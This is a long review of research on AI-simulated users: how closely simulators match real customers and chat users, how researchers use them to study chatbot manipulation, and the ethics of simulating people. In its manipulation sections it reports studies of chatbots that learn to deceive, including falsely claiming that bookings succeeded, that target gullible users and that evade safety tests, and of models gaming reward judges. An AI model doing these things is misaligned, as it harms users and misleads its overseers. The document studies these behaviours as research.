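For American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. These differences partly cancel out in the overall averages, which were 45.2% with Americans and 50% with simulated customers. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, since the agent may have been unlucky to fail all five times with the simulator.

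| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate differed by a statistically significant amount between American dialects, but not between countries. Across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors are less certain because each row is based on about 40 people, or roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level. With samples that small, chance alone would give even a perfect simulator an error of about 7 points. Still, a company that tested only with the standard simulator would have missed the dialect gap, and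 a simulator that misrepresents a group of people can also wrong them.

Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the human failures, they blamed the person, who had often misunderstood the task or done only part of it. Real customers make mistakes too, but they might remember their own errands better than role-players remember invented ones. Tests with paid role-players may therefore make real customers look harder to serve than they are.

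In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer across all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked for details, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same question in polite full sentences and finished in three turns.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
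|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change plan or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, which the paper calls testing in "easy mode".

The researchers combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they doubled the smaller of the two rates and divided the result by the sum of both. GPT-4o's score for changing plans is therefore 2 × 8.4 / (8.4 + 19.1), or about 61 out of 100. The index averages four groups of these scores with two other scores, one for calibration and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1,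 scored 76.0.

Simulators also tended to rate the agent more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1's average rating of how human-like the agent seemed was more than a full step higher than people's, on a scale of "no", "partially" and "yes". It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task.

### Tutoring, writing and everyday chat

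Simulators did better in *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which used 909 conversations between people and an AI helping them with maths or with writing a document. The best simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style. On both tasks, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That's high enough to help separate strong assistants from weak ones, but a simulator that rated every assistant far too highly could get the same correlation, so the result is weak evidence of how satisfied people would be.

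*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real chats in 16 domains, from nutrition to songwriting. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while ordinary models told to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback and volunteered more about their lives. A persona tailored to the task made them disclose even more, so adding detail to a persona can make a simulator less realistic.

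Simulated users may also ask for different things than real people do. People applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, such as a CV, while GPT-4o-mini, acting as the simulated user, tended to ask how to improve one. A test with that simulator would largely measure the chatbot's advice rather than its writing and editing.

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, found fairly low similarity across 100,000 pairs of real and simulated dialogues. The models were best at imitating people who already wrote like them.

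### Pushing back and walking away

A test for manipulation depends on how users respond when a chatbot contradicts or pressures them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took 1,777 conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Simulators then wrote their own versions of the user's next message.

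| Who replied | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Most of these recent models pushed back more than people did, so excessive agreement isn't a universal fault of simulators. Luna's responses depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken belief, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users, so it often argued against the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulator that does this is a poor substitute for a person whom a chatbot could mislead.

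Luna also often answered a challenge with "I meant...", and about half of those replies were a way of insisting. Counting them as pushback would roughly halve the difference between Luna and real users. Language models did all the labelling, and the Claude results come from only about 200 conversations.

Chen studied decisions that cost people money, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these parents, 793 paid. At several points in a sample of the conversations, a simulator wrote the parent's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one.

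Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance to the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Parents seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. The difference was especially large after a sales pitch, when the shares were 45.3% and 75.2%. One parent wrote "Busy" where the simulator asked how much the service cost.

The simulator's error was much larger for parents who didn't pay than for those who did. Adding an instruction that it could be bored or impatient nearly eliminated the average error but not this difference, so Chen concludes that simulators can't identify who should lose interest. That conclusion is doubtful, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. Parents know their own plans and finances, but the simulator has only a profile and the conversation so far, so it can't predict which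 of two similar parents will pay. This objection doesn't affect the findings about the average error and the exaggerated response to sales pitches.

This can lead a company to choose the wrong agent. In an invented example, a shop tests two agents that sell kettle warranties, each on 1,000 simulated customers. The patient agent explains the warranty once, answers questions and accepts a refusal, and it sells 200. The pushy agent asks up to three times, and each time 10% of the customers still in the chat say yes. Simulated customers never leave after refusing, so it sells 100, then 90, then 81, for a total of 271.

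Real customers are just as likely to say yes each time they are asked, but two-thirds of those who refuse then close the window. Of 1,000 customers, 100 buy a warranty the first time the pushy agent asks. Of the 900 who refuse, 300 stay and 30 of them buy when asked again. Of the 270 who refuse a second time, 90 stay and nine buy. The patient agent does nothing to make customers leave.

| Agent | Sales to simulated customers | Sales to real customers |
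|---|---|---|
| Patient | 200 | 200 |
| Pushy | 271 | 139 |

The shop would choose the pushy agent and lose 61 sales for every 1,000 customers. The simulated customers are more likely than real ones to stay for the next offer, but no more likely to buy at any one moment, which matches Chen's data. If the shop also trained its agent on these simulated sales, the agent would learn to push harder.

### Why helpful models make poor customers

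A model told to play an annoyed customer keeps many of the habits it learned as an assistant, such as being thorough and friendly. Chen suggests that the training data also contain very few examples of people losing interest, such as by giving one-word excuses or going silent.

An experiment by Naous and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained user simulators from versions of the same model saved before and after its training as an assistant. Those built from the earlier version better predicted what real users would write. Helpfulness training can't be the whole explanation, though, since it doesn't obviously account for Luna's habit of correcting its own side. Huang suggests that the model reacts like an expert checking facts.

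Better instructions don't reliably make simulated users more like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a small trial in which the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

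*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used a program to improve a user simulator's instructions by repeatedly rewriting them and comparing the results with real conversations. Some of the resulting personas answered only one question at a time or withheld the order number at first. Judges took these simulated customers for people 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real people and far more often than the ordinary simulator (46.5%).

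An agent trained partly on these varied customers succeeded in 36.4% of tasks with real people, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on ordinary simulated customers. The paper describes this gain of about seven percentage points as a 23% improvement, which is the relative increase. A rough calculation suggests that the difference could be due to chance, since the two agents had only 239 chats in total.

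### Training on the human side of conversations

A more thorough remedy is to train a model on what people write. For UserLM, Naous and colleagues started with about 384,000 English conversations from WildChat. They had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted, so that the simulator would have to produce its own wording. They then trained a small model to predict each user message from that summary and the conversation so far. They also trained it to predict an end-of-conversation marker after the chatbot's last reply, so that it learned when to stop.

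UserLM's opening messages were about as varied as real users', while GPT-4o's were more repetitive. A GPT-4o assistant's success rate in coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user.

A simulator that gives agents lower scores isn't necessarily more accurate. On τ-bench, agents did worse with UserLM than with people, probably because UserLM had trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM's index score was 62.0, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. Yet Liu and colleagues found UserLM the most realistic overall of the seven simulators they compared. That comparison favored UserLM because some of the real chats came from WildChat, but the results suggest that a simulator can imitate users well in ordinary chat and poorly in customer service.

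Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, used a much wider range of human behaviour. They built their simulator, usually written OdysSim, in four steps:

1. They collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chatbot logs, online arguments and psychology experiments. Where a conversation had no description of the speaker, a model wrote one from the first 60% of the turns, so that it couldn't give away the ending.
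2. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on this collection, using a version that hadn't yet learned to be an assistant. Its average score on 23 tests of human simulation rose from 26.9 to 41.1.
3. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make a separate expert for each test. Each expert wrote several responses, a program or another model scored them, and training made responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.
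4. They trained the model from the second step to imitate the experts' best responses. Its average rose to 64.6, close to the 65.2 of GPT-5.5, a much more general model.

Some experts learned to exploit the scoring. One sometimes announced in the middle of a dialogue that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Others gave bland replies such as "I'm fine", because short answers contain fewer mistakes for a judge to find. The researchers added penalties and changed the scoring rules to stop this.

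They then tested the finished simulator on τ-bench, which wasn't in its training data. It scored 93.2 on the measure of how customers react, almost the same as the 93.5 for real people.

| Measure | People compared with each other | OdysSim | Ordinary assistant version of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 93.5 | 93.2 | 80.3 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 88.2 | 74.3 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
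| Conversation style | 87.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Agreement with people's ratings | 97.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Calibration error (points; lower is better) | 8.1 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 75.4 | 71.4 |

OdysSim's near-perfect score for reactions is based on how often messages contain emotional language, accusations or changes of plan anywhere in the conversation. A simulator could score 100 even if its complaints, though as frequent as real people's, always came at the wrong moments. The score therefore doesn't show that OdysSim is a valid substitute for customers.

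The calibration error matters more to a company that wants to know how its agent will perform. The agent's success rates with OdysSim and with real people differed by about 25 points on average across difficulty levels. When GPT-4o simulated the users, the error was under 10 points, even though GPT-4o sounds much less like a customer. A company that chose a simulator by its reaction score would get a worse estimate of how often its agent succeeds.

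### What current simulators are good enough for

Simulated users are good enough for finding faults in an agent. If an agent invents a deadline while talking to a simulated retired teacher, the fault is real even if real retired teachers don't write that way. A test that finds no faults is weaker evidence that the agent behaves well, because a patient, well-informed simulated customer may never create the situation in which the agent would misbehave.

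Simulators are also useful for quickly comparing many versions of an agent, at least when the differences are large and several simulators agree. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends then having people try the agents on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether the ranking holds. For tutoring and writing assistants, results from Dou and colleagues give some reason to expect it will.

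Current simulators can't reliably predict how many real people an agent will serve successfully or how satisfied those people will be. They are also poor at showing whether an agent treats speakers of different dialects equally well. They are least suitable for choosing between sales or persuasion tactics, because their errors can favour tactics that drive people away. A company that wants to use them to choose tactics should first check them against records of its real customers, including those who left without buying anything.

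## What tests on simulated users reveal about manipulation

Simulated users are a poor guide to which sales tactics work, but researchers still use them to study manipulation, mainly because nobody gets hurt. Sabour and colleagues' experiment had to exclude people who might be vulnerable to distress. With a simulator, a tester can invent a user who is grieving or addicted to gambling and expose a thousand copies to a chatbot that behaves very badly. Akbulut and colleagues added simulated conversations to their human experiments partly because they could tell the model to act more adversarially than would have been acceptable with real participants. Testers can also afford to run thousands of simulated conversations, which helps them catch rare behaviour.

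### Training a chatbot to please simulated users

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied where this might lead by putting language models in the users' place. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and repeated four steps:

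1. The chatbot talks to simulated users about subjects such as addiction, travel bookings and politics.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

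Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure earned low ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted approval for drinking, gambling or stealing, and the chatbot learned to give it.

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of their simulated users sensible, with as few as 2% gullible. The chatbot received notes about each user, much like the facts that commercial chatbots store about their users. The notes described gullible users as easily convinced or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users while giving everyone else proper advice.

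Suppose 98 of 100 users rate an honest reply 8 and a manipulative one 2, while the other two, who are gullible, rate an honest reply 4 and a manipulative one 9.

| What the chatbot does | Total rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 98 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 792 | 7.92 |
| Manipulates everyone | 98 × 2 + 2 × 9 = 214 | 2.14 |
| Manipulates only the gullible users | 98 × 8 + 2 × 9 = 802 | 8.02 |

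A company watching the average rating would hardly notice a rise from 7.92 to 8.02. But the training method uses only the highest-rated and lowest-rated sixteenths, or about six conversations each out of 100. The two manipulative conversations, rated 9, would be in the top six, so a third of the examples the chatbot learns to imitate would be manipulative. If the chatbot were honest with the two gullible users instead, they would rate those conversations 4, which would put them in the bottom six, and training would discourage honesty with gullible users.

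The chatbot still has to identify the gullible users. With these ratings, it gains five points by manipulating a gullible user and loses six by manipulating anyone else, so manipulation raises its expected rating only when the chance that the user is gullible is above about 55%. Only two users in 100 are gullible, so a clue would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that high. A note describing someone as easily convinced could be a strong enough clue, but a nervous tone probably wouldn't be.

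In another test, Williams and colleagues removed the notes and gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others. But half the users in that test were gullible, which made guessing much less risky. The experiments don't show that a chatbot could pick out gullible users from clues that weak if they made up only 2% of users.

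### Safeguards that failed

The researchers added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. A company relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Another safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

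When only 2% of the users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A tester can therefore miss targeted manipulation by leaving out the kind of user it targets. Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not reveal the manipulation either. When the researchers had it write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

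Williams and colleagues designed the simulated gullible users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority would. They didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions.

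Later work suggests that harmful behaviour can increase even when nobody makes the simulated users gullible. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with varied personas chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the messages they chose. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

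Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to at most 2.6%. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in posts by the other model, Qwen, from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts.

### Simulated scammers and simulated victims

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models played both the scammer and the target. Eight models took part in 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, covering ten kinds of fraud. The scam succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of conversations, depending on the language. The simulated victim recognised the scam in about a third of all conversations, and many of the rest reached the ten-turn limit without a result.

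These figures don't mean that about 95% of people would be safe. The victim's instructions described a potentially suspicious situation, a hint that real targets don't get. Ten turns are also too few to reproduce the weeks of friendship that make romance scams work. And the victim had nothing to lose, because the researchers used placeholders instead of real codes and account details. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial with people, an AI persuaded 46% of participants to install an app. That was a milder request, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the trial is a reason not to be reassured by the simulated rate.

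The study gives better evidence about the models playing the scammers. It can't show how often models refuse to run scams, because Yuan and colleagues chose models that could stay in the role without constant interruptions from safety features. Even so, roughly a fifth of the English conversations and more than a quarter of the Chinese ones broke down, on average after fewer than three turns. The researchers think that safety features caused many of these early failures and that some Chinese wording may trigger these features more easily. A developer who tested a model's resistance to misuse in only one language could therefore misjudge how it behaves in another.

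### Simulated users in distress

People in a mental health crisis are among the hardest to study in an experiment, and a general-purpose model is a poor substitute because it tends to be too cooperative. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built a user simulator from conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the team work. They first trained a Llama model on up to 160,000 anonymised sessions with real users.

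They then trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell real sessions from simulated ones. After each user message, it estimates the probability pₜ that the session is real. The simulator's reward for a message depends on how much the message changes that estimate:

rₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁))

Suppose a simulated user says, "Thank you, that is a really insightful point", and the discriminator's estimate drops from 50% to 20%. The reward is the change in log odds, log(0.25) − log(1), or about −1.4. If the user had instead said "idk, maybe" and the estimate had risen to 60%, the reward would have been about +0.4. The researchers took the two messages with the lowest rewards, generated eight alternatives, and trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing ones. They did this three times, with a new discriminator each time.

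The discriminator became much worse at spotting the simulator. The simulated users also behaved in negative and resistant ways that ordinary models playing users did not. Zhu and colleagues then ran the simulator with 14 versions of the chatbot and had GPT-5 identify the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot's failure rate with simulated users correlated strongly with its failure rate with real ones.

This is good evidence that a well-trained simulator can help a company compare chatbots before release. It is less useful for estimating how often a chatbot will fail, because a strong correlation doesn't mean the failure rates match. The evidence also covers only the chatbot's mistakes, not their effects on people.

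Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers could also use such simulators to train chatbots. That could recreate the problem that Williams and colleagues found. If some real users approve of harmful advice, an accurate simulator will sometimes reproduce that approval, and training a chatbot to get approval will reward it for giving that advice.

### The same model with simulated and real participants

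Some tests don't measure the user's reaction. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) evaluates attempts to persuade people on harmful topics, using a second model to mark whether each message tries to persuade the user, regardless of whether it succeeds. In a test like this, it might seem that the simulated user only needs to keep the conversation going.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the choice of user still matters. They had Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy with simulated participants who varied in knowledge and resistance, and compared its replies with those it gave real people.

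| Instructions to the model | Replies with a manipulative cue, simulated participants | Replies with a manipulative cue, real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Hidden goal only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| Help the participant decide | 1.9% | Not tested |

The simulated conversations gave the same order as conversations with real people, and the same three cues were the most common in both. But the rates were more than twice as high in the simulation, so a company that used it to estimate how often its model manipulates users would have greatly overestimated the frequency.

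Akbulut and colleagues think the gap probably arose because the simulated participants talked differently. Half of the personas told the participant to challenge the model's suggestions, which may have led the model to apply more pressure. If so, overly agreeable simulated users could make a chatbot look better behaved than it is.

The model that counted the cues also made mistakes. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. Because it judged both the simulated and the real conversations, its errors affect the comparison less than they affect the individual rates.

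### Whether people would give in

Simulated users can therefore show what a chatbot will try, but not how often. They are much weaker evidence of whether real people would give in. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three subjects, such as weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then played each participant, using the person's real starting view, background and personality.

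Five of the six models showed no overall bias towards either side, but the simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones, and by smaller amounts. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, and when they weren't given the real participants' starting views, their predictions failed altogether. A tester who wants to know which message would manipulate which person needs the information these models got wrong.

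*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulated user might therefore ignore a companion chatbot's plea that would keep a real person talking, but believe a fake expert whom a real person would doubt.

The choice of simulator can also change which persuader looks most effective. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the others changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back. An ordinary simulated target scored 64.7 out of 100 for resembling a person, compared with 80.0 for real people. A target that kept track of several related beliefs and updated them after each argument scored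 81.3. Another language model gave these scores based on how human each target seemed, so they don't show that the second target predicted what people would do.

Simulated opinions can also be very sensitive to the last message. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the message before a simulated Reddit user's reply. Adding favourable arguments moved the user's stance by 0.45 on a scale from −1 to +1, while rewording the message made little difference. The researchers warn that this isn't evidence of how real opinions change.

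None of these benchmarks measures how people respond to scams, but *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It took 30 tests from 15 studies of people. In one of those studies, people who had a $10 anonymous gift card tended to keep it when offered a traceable $12 card. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer and larger models weren't reliably better.

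Some combinations of model and instructions scored above 95 on tests of behaviour, but this doesn't mean that they matched people closely. When a simulated effect goes in the right direction, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100),

where r is how many times as common the behaviour is in one situation as in the other, up to a limit of 100. Suppose 70% of people reveal a secret on a casual website and 50% do on a formal one. A simulator that reproduced those figures exactly would have an r of 1.4 and score only 54. To score 95, it would need an r of about 63. A very high score may therefore mean that the simulator hugely exaggerated the effect.

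El and Zou's work provides the best evidence that simulated users can predict people's choices. Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 55.9% of comparisons. People shown pairs of pitches chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. So a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones, and the simulation predicted the trained model's success rate with people to within half a percentage point.

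That result covers one model and one kind of message, and people only said which pitch made them more likely to buy. It is an average, and Pohl and colleagues found that simulators can get averages right even when they are wrong about individuals. Because only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, deception can't explain much of people's preference for them.

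## Ethical limits on simulating people

When a chatbot lies to a simulated customer, no customer gets hurt, but the simulation can still wrong other people, such as those whose private conversations were used to train it or a group that it misrepresents. "Simulating a person" can mean at least four different things, and who is at risk depends on the kind of simulation.

| Kind of simulation | Example | Who could be wronged, and how |
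|---|---|---|
| An invented persona | Ruth, the retired teacher with the leaking kettle | No particular person, unless someone passes the persona off as real |
| A typical member of a group | A model told to answer as a young conservative or a person with impaired vision | Members of the group, if the answers misrepresent them and someone acts on those answers |
| A copy of a named individual | A model that answers from one person's interview | That person, through a leak, a false quotation or a use they never agreed to |
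| A model trained on many people's conversations | UserLM, trained on WildChat | The people who wrote the messages, and anyone they mentioned |

These kinds can overlap. Ruth is invented, but a tester who makes her polite and uneasy about arguments may be drawing on a stereotype of older women.

### Permission to copy a person

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated copies of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. When a researcher asks a copy a question, a program gives a language model that person's whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and instructs it to imitate them.

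The copies answered a national survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. That doesn't mean 85% of the answers were right. The copies matched about 69% of people's answers, while people matched 81% of their own:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Models given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71. In a smaller test with 100 of the participants, removing a random 80% of each interview lowered the score only to 0.79. About 24 minutes of the right kind of talk may therefore be enough to improve on a guess based on demographics. Some people have published that much about themselves in podcasts or forum posts, so a developer could try to simulate them without asking.

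Park and colleagues asked participants for consent, and spent more than six months working out the procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that the models were meant to predict their behaviour, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more about them than current ones could. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team will try to honour deletion requests for 25 years. Participants earned $60 for the first stage and $30 for the second, plus a bonus of up to $10.

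The team planned two levels of access. Academics who signed an agreement could get combined answers to fixed questions. To ask individual copies new questions, they would first have to explain their purpose and the possible harm to participants, and get approval. In the policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2025) say they decided against a public release. They warn that the interviews could leak, or that someone could manipulate a copy into making defamatory statements and attribute them to the real person. They also propose a log that would let participants see what their copies were doing and withdraw permission later.

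The right to withdraw is limited, because deleting a participant's transcript stops the simulated copy from answering new questions but can't take back answers that researchers have already used. The log would help only if participants kept checking it. Still, the team seems to have been about as frank about the risks as it could have been.

Three members of the team later co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. In a 2026 revision of the study, they say that Stanford University holds the interviews and that nobody will use them or the copies commercially. Simile therefore needs permission from other people. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that investors valued the company at $2 billion. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, says in *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) that Simile created 400,000 digital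 twins for the pharmacy chain CVS, to help get patients to take their medicine as prescribed. The article contrasts Simile, which uses in-depth interviews, with its competitor Aaru, which builds simulated populations from public and licensed data.

People can refuse an interview, but if a company licenses their data, they may never learn that it was used in a simulation. A simulated population, however, needn't contain a copy of any particular person. In either case, consent to academic use doesn't imply consent to commercial use, because a person may be happy to help social scientists and still object to a company asking their copy how high a price they would accept.

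### Permission to learn from conversations

The people whose chats make up WildChat agreed to have them collected anonymously in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Naous and colleagues later used many of those conversations to train UserLM. Permission to study a conversation may not cover training a simulator on it.

One argument for training a user simulator on conversations shared for research is that it copies nobody in particular and may make chatbots safer for everyone. Researchers also can't go back and ask anonymous users for permission. The main objection is that training produces a tool that behaves like people, rather than just knowledge about them, and someone else can use that tool for other purposes. A person might gladly help researchers learn how people ask for medical advice, but not want to help a company rehearse its sales pitches.

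Users also can't consent for other people. Liu and colleagues labelled real chats with categories that included diseases and allergies, but also family, friends and employers. Removing the user's name doesn't necessarily protect a sister whose illness the user describes.

One way to decide is to apply contextual integrity, which Li and colleagues list among the main theories of how people handle privacy. Under this theory, information should move only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. For example, Slingshot AI's simulator learned from anonymised sessions with a mental health chatbot. Using it to find the chatbot's mistakes plausibly fits what users would expect, but selling it to an advertiser wouldn't, even though the data would be the same and just as anonymous.

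This test is more useful than arguing about whether "research" in a consent form includes training. But its answer depends on who will use the simulator later, which users can't know when they agree. Developers could avoid most of the problem with future data by asking about training separately and naming the permitted uses.

### Speaking for a group

A simulator can misrepresent people without using anyone's private data. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities to test whether a model answering as a member of a group resembles the group's members or outsiders' ideas of them.

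Model training gives reason to expect two faults in simulated people. Writers seldom state their identity, so much of what a model associates with a label such as "impaired vision" comes from other people writing about the group. Training also favours likely answers, which makes simulated members of a group too similar to each other. Experiments found both faults.

Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members support a new law. A simulator that gives every member the group's most likely answer will show all 100 supporting it. This result gets the majority view right but leaves out the 40 opponents.

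Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson reduced the faults but did not remove them with changes such as suggesting an identity through a name instead of a label, or making the model's word choice more random. They connect the problem to a long history of other people speaking for marginalised groups and dismissing what those groups know from experience.

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible example of flattening. The researchers asked 800 simulated specialists from four professions to review the same patient's record for a clinical trial. The association between a specialist's profession and top priority was 0.93, on a scale where 1 means that profession completely determines the answer. It fell to 0.06 when the researchers left out the persona descriptions. Pharmacists may well look at a patient's medicines first, and the study had no human specialists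 for comparison, but real pharmacists would probably disagree with each other more often than the simulated ones did.

More information about individuals can reduce stereotyping in simulations. When Park and colleagues gave a model only demographic facts, its survey accuracy differed by 12.4 percentage points between the political groups it simulated best and worst. With full interviews, the gap shrank to 7.9 points. Fair representation therefore conflicts with privacy, because the method that best reduced stereotyping in that study required a two-hour interview about each person's life.

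Studies of real people misrepresent groups too, as defenders of simulation can point out. Only 2.3% of Park and colleagues' participants hadn't finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, but readers can see that shortfall and allow for it. A simulated sample, however, can include the right number of people from every group and still give the wrong answers for some of them. For instance, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

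### What people lose when a model takes their place

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew and colleagues (2024) object in principle to replacing human research participants with AI. They reviewed proposals to do so, which typically promised lower costs and more diverse data. They argue that these proposals conflict with what they identify as the values behind involving people, namely representation, inclusion and understanding. A simulated participant can supply data, but using one in place of a person removes that person's chance to tell the researchers they are asking the wrong question, or to refuse to answer it.

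Even an accurate simulation of public opinion can't replace public consultation, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulated how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. The government could use that method to find confusing passages before consulting the public. If it skipped the consultation, Canadians would lose their chance to influence the strategy, even if the simulation had predicted every answer correctly.

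*No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper* (2025) argues that simulations let researchers explore economic policies without the ethical and practical constraints of human experiments. Jacy Anthis, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2025), says people don't sit still for long experiments. For one client, Zhu and colleagues simulated 900 patients in India with specified illnesses, treatments and household resources, a group that would be expensive to recruit. For another, they tested new contract terms without risking the client's relationships with its customers. They present their results as ideas to test on people later.

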